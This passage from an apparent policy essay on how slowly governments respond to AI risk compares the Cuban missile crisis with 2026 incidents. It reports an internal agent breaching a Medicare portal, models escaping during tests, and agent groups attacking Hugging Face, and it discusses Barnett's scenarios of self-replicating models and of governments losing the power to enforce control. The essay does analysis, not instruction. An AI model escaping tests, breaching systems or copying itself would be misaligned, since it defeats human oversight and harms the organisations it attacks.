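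In October, the EU AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents themselves, after finding the documents they had voluntarily disclosed insufficient (Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026, summarising a Euronews report). The Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and how the companies have changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Formal investigations could open in December or January, but on 6 December *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted the Commission as still assessing the replies.

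| | Cuban missile crisis | Medicare breach | Hugging Face and three other organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 16–28 October 1962 | 19 June 2026 | Summer 2026 |
| Disclosure | Kennedy tells the public on 22 October | OpenAI emails the agency on 10 September; public by 24 September | July 2026 |
| Official response | Hotline agreement, 20 June 1963 | Plan for a regulator, 10 November | General requests in August; questions about the incidents in October |
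| Binding rule | Test ban in force, 10 October 1963 | None; law due in 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026, but lawyers dispute whether they apply |
| Released meanwhile | Nothing that affected either agreement | Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, Kimi K3.1 Pro |

The Commission could demand answers under an existing law, whereas the Australian government would have had to pass a new one. The Commission still wasn't especially quick, and the Act may not cover the case, because it exempts research activities and both companies' models escaped during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts doubt that the Act applies that broadly.

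The exemption probably seemed harmless to its drafters. When testing a model meant asking a chatbot questions in an office, an unreleased model could hardly hurt anyone outside. That stopped being true once companies began testing agents that could use the internet and break into computers. If the doubters are right, the Act's trigger became outdated in this respect within about a year of its duties taking effect, though the duty to assess and reduce risks still makes sense.

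### Which lessons are general?

One reply to the objection is that the most important lessons from a crisis don't depend on the details of a model. The Medicare breach supports this, since much of what went wrong was administrative. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, a report by the prime minister's department, calls the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". It recommends that the government consider compulsory AI safety reporting with deadlines. It also finds that the government's procedures work well for malicious cyberattacks but were not designed for a novel incident of this kind.

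OpenAI took at least 29 days to send its email after recording the breach. A compulsory deadline could have cut most of that delay, and a named emergency contact would have cut several of the nine days that followed. The hotline offers the same lesson, which should remain useful here for about as long.

Neither measure would have shortened the period of up to 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach. A company can't report what it hasn't noticed, and it needs better monitoring to notice sooner. If new models are becoming harder to monitor, a law that prescribed the best monitoring method of autumn 2026 might fail within a year or two.

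A right to inspect a company's models and records should stay useful for a long time, but what inspectors do with that access will have to change often. Under the Australian plan, the regulator could penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models by the government's AI Safety Institute, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

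Criminal law could use general wording too. It is unclear whether the June breach broke any Australian law, which weakens the view that existing law already covers most new technology. The government's review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model causes harm that the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Like a duty of reasonable care, the offence's wording could remain usable as the technology changes.

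So this reply works only for a limited class of rules. Reporting duties, contacts and access help a government find out about a danger sooner. The government still has to decide which safeguards an agent needs before a company may connect it to the internet, and the answer may well change from one year to the next. The hotline had the same limitation. It improved communication in a crisis, but the treaties that limited missiles took another nine years and then became outdated.

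### Chips and data centres

Governments could also base their rules on hardware, which changes more slowly than models. Barnett notes that a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and that new ways of making them have historically taken decades to mature. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. A lesson about where chips come from and how to track them could therefore stay true for many years, a long *V* by AI standards.

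This comes closer to fissile material than anything else in AI, but the resemblance is incomplete. A bomb needed a few kilograms of plutonium in 1945 and still does. The number of chips needed for a given ability keeps falling. If a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train today, and better methods cut that number threefold a year, it will take about 370 chips after three years and about 40 after five. If methods improve sixfold a year, one or two chips would be enough after five years. (Small training runs have gained less from better methods than large ones, so the real decline may be slower.)

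A chip-tracking system would still work as designed after those five years, but it would have to cover far smaller groups of chips. Developers are also learning to spread one training run across several sites, which would let someone combine clusters that are each too small to attract attention. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or reducing their maximum size, but concedes that lower limits make tracking more intrusive.

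Hardware rules probably give governments more time than rules about particular models do. This helps mainly with controlling training, because an already trained model can run on a few chips.

### Can AI speed up government?

Governments could shorten *L* instead of relying on lessons with a long *V*, and AI might help them do so. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, used AI tools to compile its annual cyber threat report, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Australia Warns of 'Unprecedented' AI Threat* (2026). In October, the Australian government took down several of its websites and urgently patched them after outside researchers used AI to find flaws in a common programming language. On 10 November Burke said, without mentioning those websites, that the government should be able to use AI to find vulnerabilities "before others do".

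This is convincing for software repair, because the person who finds a flaw can often fix it without asking a legislature. AI could also watch for unread security emails, compare incident reports from many companies and draft legal text. These uses would shorten two of the five stages of revision lag, noticing and drafting.

Better drafting software would do much less to speed up agreement and adoption, where most of the delay has been. The European Commission had a finished study of its compute threshold in October 2025, and better software would not have settled whether to raise the figure. In the Medicare case, an unread email accounted for perhaps a day and a half of the 144 days. Voters may not want agreement and adoption to go much faster, since consultation and parliamentary debate are partly meant to give opponents time to object. The companies also use AI to speed up their research,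 so a government that works somewhat faster may remain just as far behind.

### Slowing the technology

Slower progress would lengthen *V* for every lesson that depends on what models can do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for this on 12 September 2026, writing that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, explains that he wants companies to keep developing models but to take long enough over each advance to make the model safe, with outside evaluators confirming that they have. In July, more than a thousand people working at AI laboratories had asked for some mechanism to control the pace.

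Amodei worries most about large groups of agents working together, as in the attack on Hugging Face. He thinks that within six to twelve months, or between March and September 2027, such a group could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Australia's law may not be in force by then. This is one executive's forecast and could easily be wrong, but if he is right, a government that waited for the lessons of the next incident would have little time to act.

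The gain from slowing AI progress could be large. Over an eighteen-month legislative process, time horizons grow about 23-fold if they double every four months, but less than fivefold if they double every eight. At the slower pace, legislators could write rules for models that at least resemble the ones the rules end up covering.

A slowdown also needs agreement, so it has its own *L*. Amodei wants the American government to mediate between companies or give them a narrow exemption from competition law, because rivals who agree to hold back a product may be breaking that law. Mediation could start without a new statute, which makes it faster than most of the alternatives. Even so, in early December, OpenAI and Anthropic were still arguing over whether perplexity was a suitable measure for setting a limit.

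A slowdown would have to cover models inside the laboratory, where governments currently see least. The agent that breached the Medicare portal was internal, so a pause in public releases would not have stopped it. Constantin points out that EU law already requires several things Amodei's essay asks for, including documented testing and incident reports, and that the essay does not mention Europe.

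### Does the power to act expire first?

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) adds a reason to doubt the hopeful argument. Even if a lesson stays true and a government writes it into law in time, the government may by then have lost the means to enforce it.

Barnett has in mind a government that decides AI development is too dangerous to continue. It would ban training runs above a set size, put large groups of chips into monitored data centres and check that other countries were doing likewise. The paper lists fifteen developments that would make this harder. It rates four of them as reversible, including lobbying by AI companies and countries' refusal to accept inspections. Six would be difficult to reverse, such as the spread of untracked chips and society's growing dependence on AI. The other five would be almost impossible to reverse:

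- continued improvement in training methods;
- new kinds of AI, or greater use of inference compute, that make thresholds on training compute ineffective;
- the training of a catastrophically dangerous model;
- the release of such a model;
- the release of a model that can keep itself running and copy itself without human help.

The list includes training separately from release because developers make many copies of a model's weights during ordinary training, and no one yet knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy has been deleted. Removal was much easier to verify in 1962, when American aircraft photographed Soviet missiles on the decks of the ships carrying them home from Cuba.

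So for the strictest rules, *L* has to be shorter than both *V* and the time a government has left in which it can enforce them. Barnett thinks nobody can say how much time that is. There are no clear points of no return, and a government may recognise one only after passing it. The paper therefore recommends acting early.

This argument is more convincing about the direction of change than about its timing. Governments can't make published methods secret again or recall downloaded model weights. But the reversibility ratings are one researcher's judgments, and without any dates, the advice to act early would have been equally valid in 2020. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development, and the plan requires very high certainty that nobody is cheating. The paper acknowledges that monitoring for cheating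 matters less to governments that rely on liability or company reporting, as Australia mostly would.

Political support for restraining AI could also grow. Barnett expects dependence on AI and the influence of AI companies to make restraint harder, but allows that job losses and misuse could turn the public against AI. The incidents of 2026 had some effect of this kind. Australia had a plan for a regulator within five months of a breach that Albanese himself called minor in its direct effects. A late response may therefore have more public support but be less effective, because the technical means of restraining AI may have weakened by then.

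Most of what Barnett wants governments to do now is modest compared with a ban. They would track chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places, fund research on monitoring and require companies to report incidents and capabilities. These measures overlap heavily with the general lessons of the Medicare breach, and an official could draft most of them without knowing what the models of 2028 will be able to do. The test-ban negotiators had the same advantage in August 1962, when they drafted a treaty on explosions in the atmosphere that they could keep until their leaders were frightened enough to sign it.
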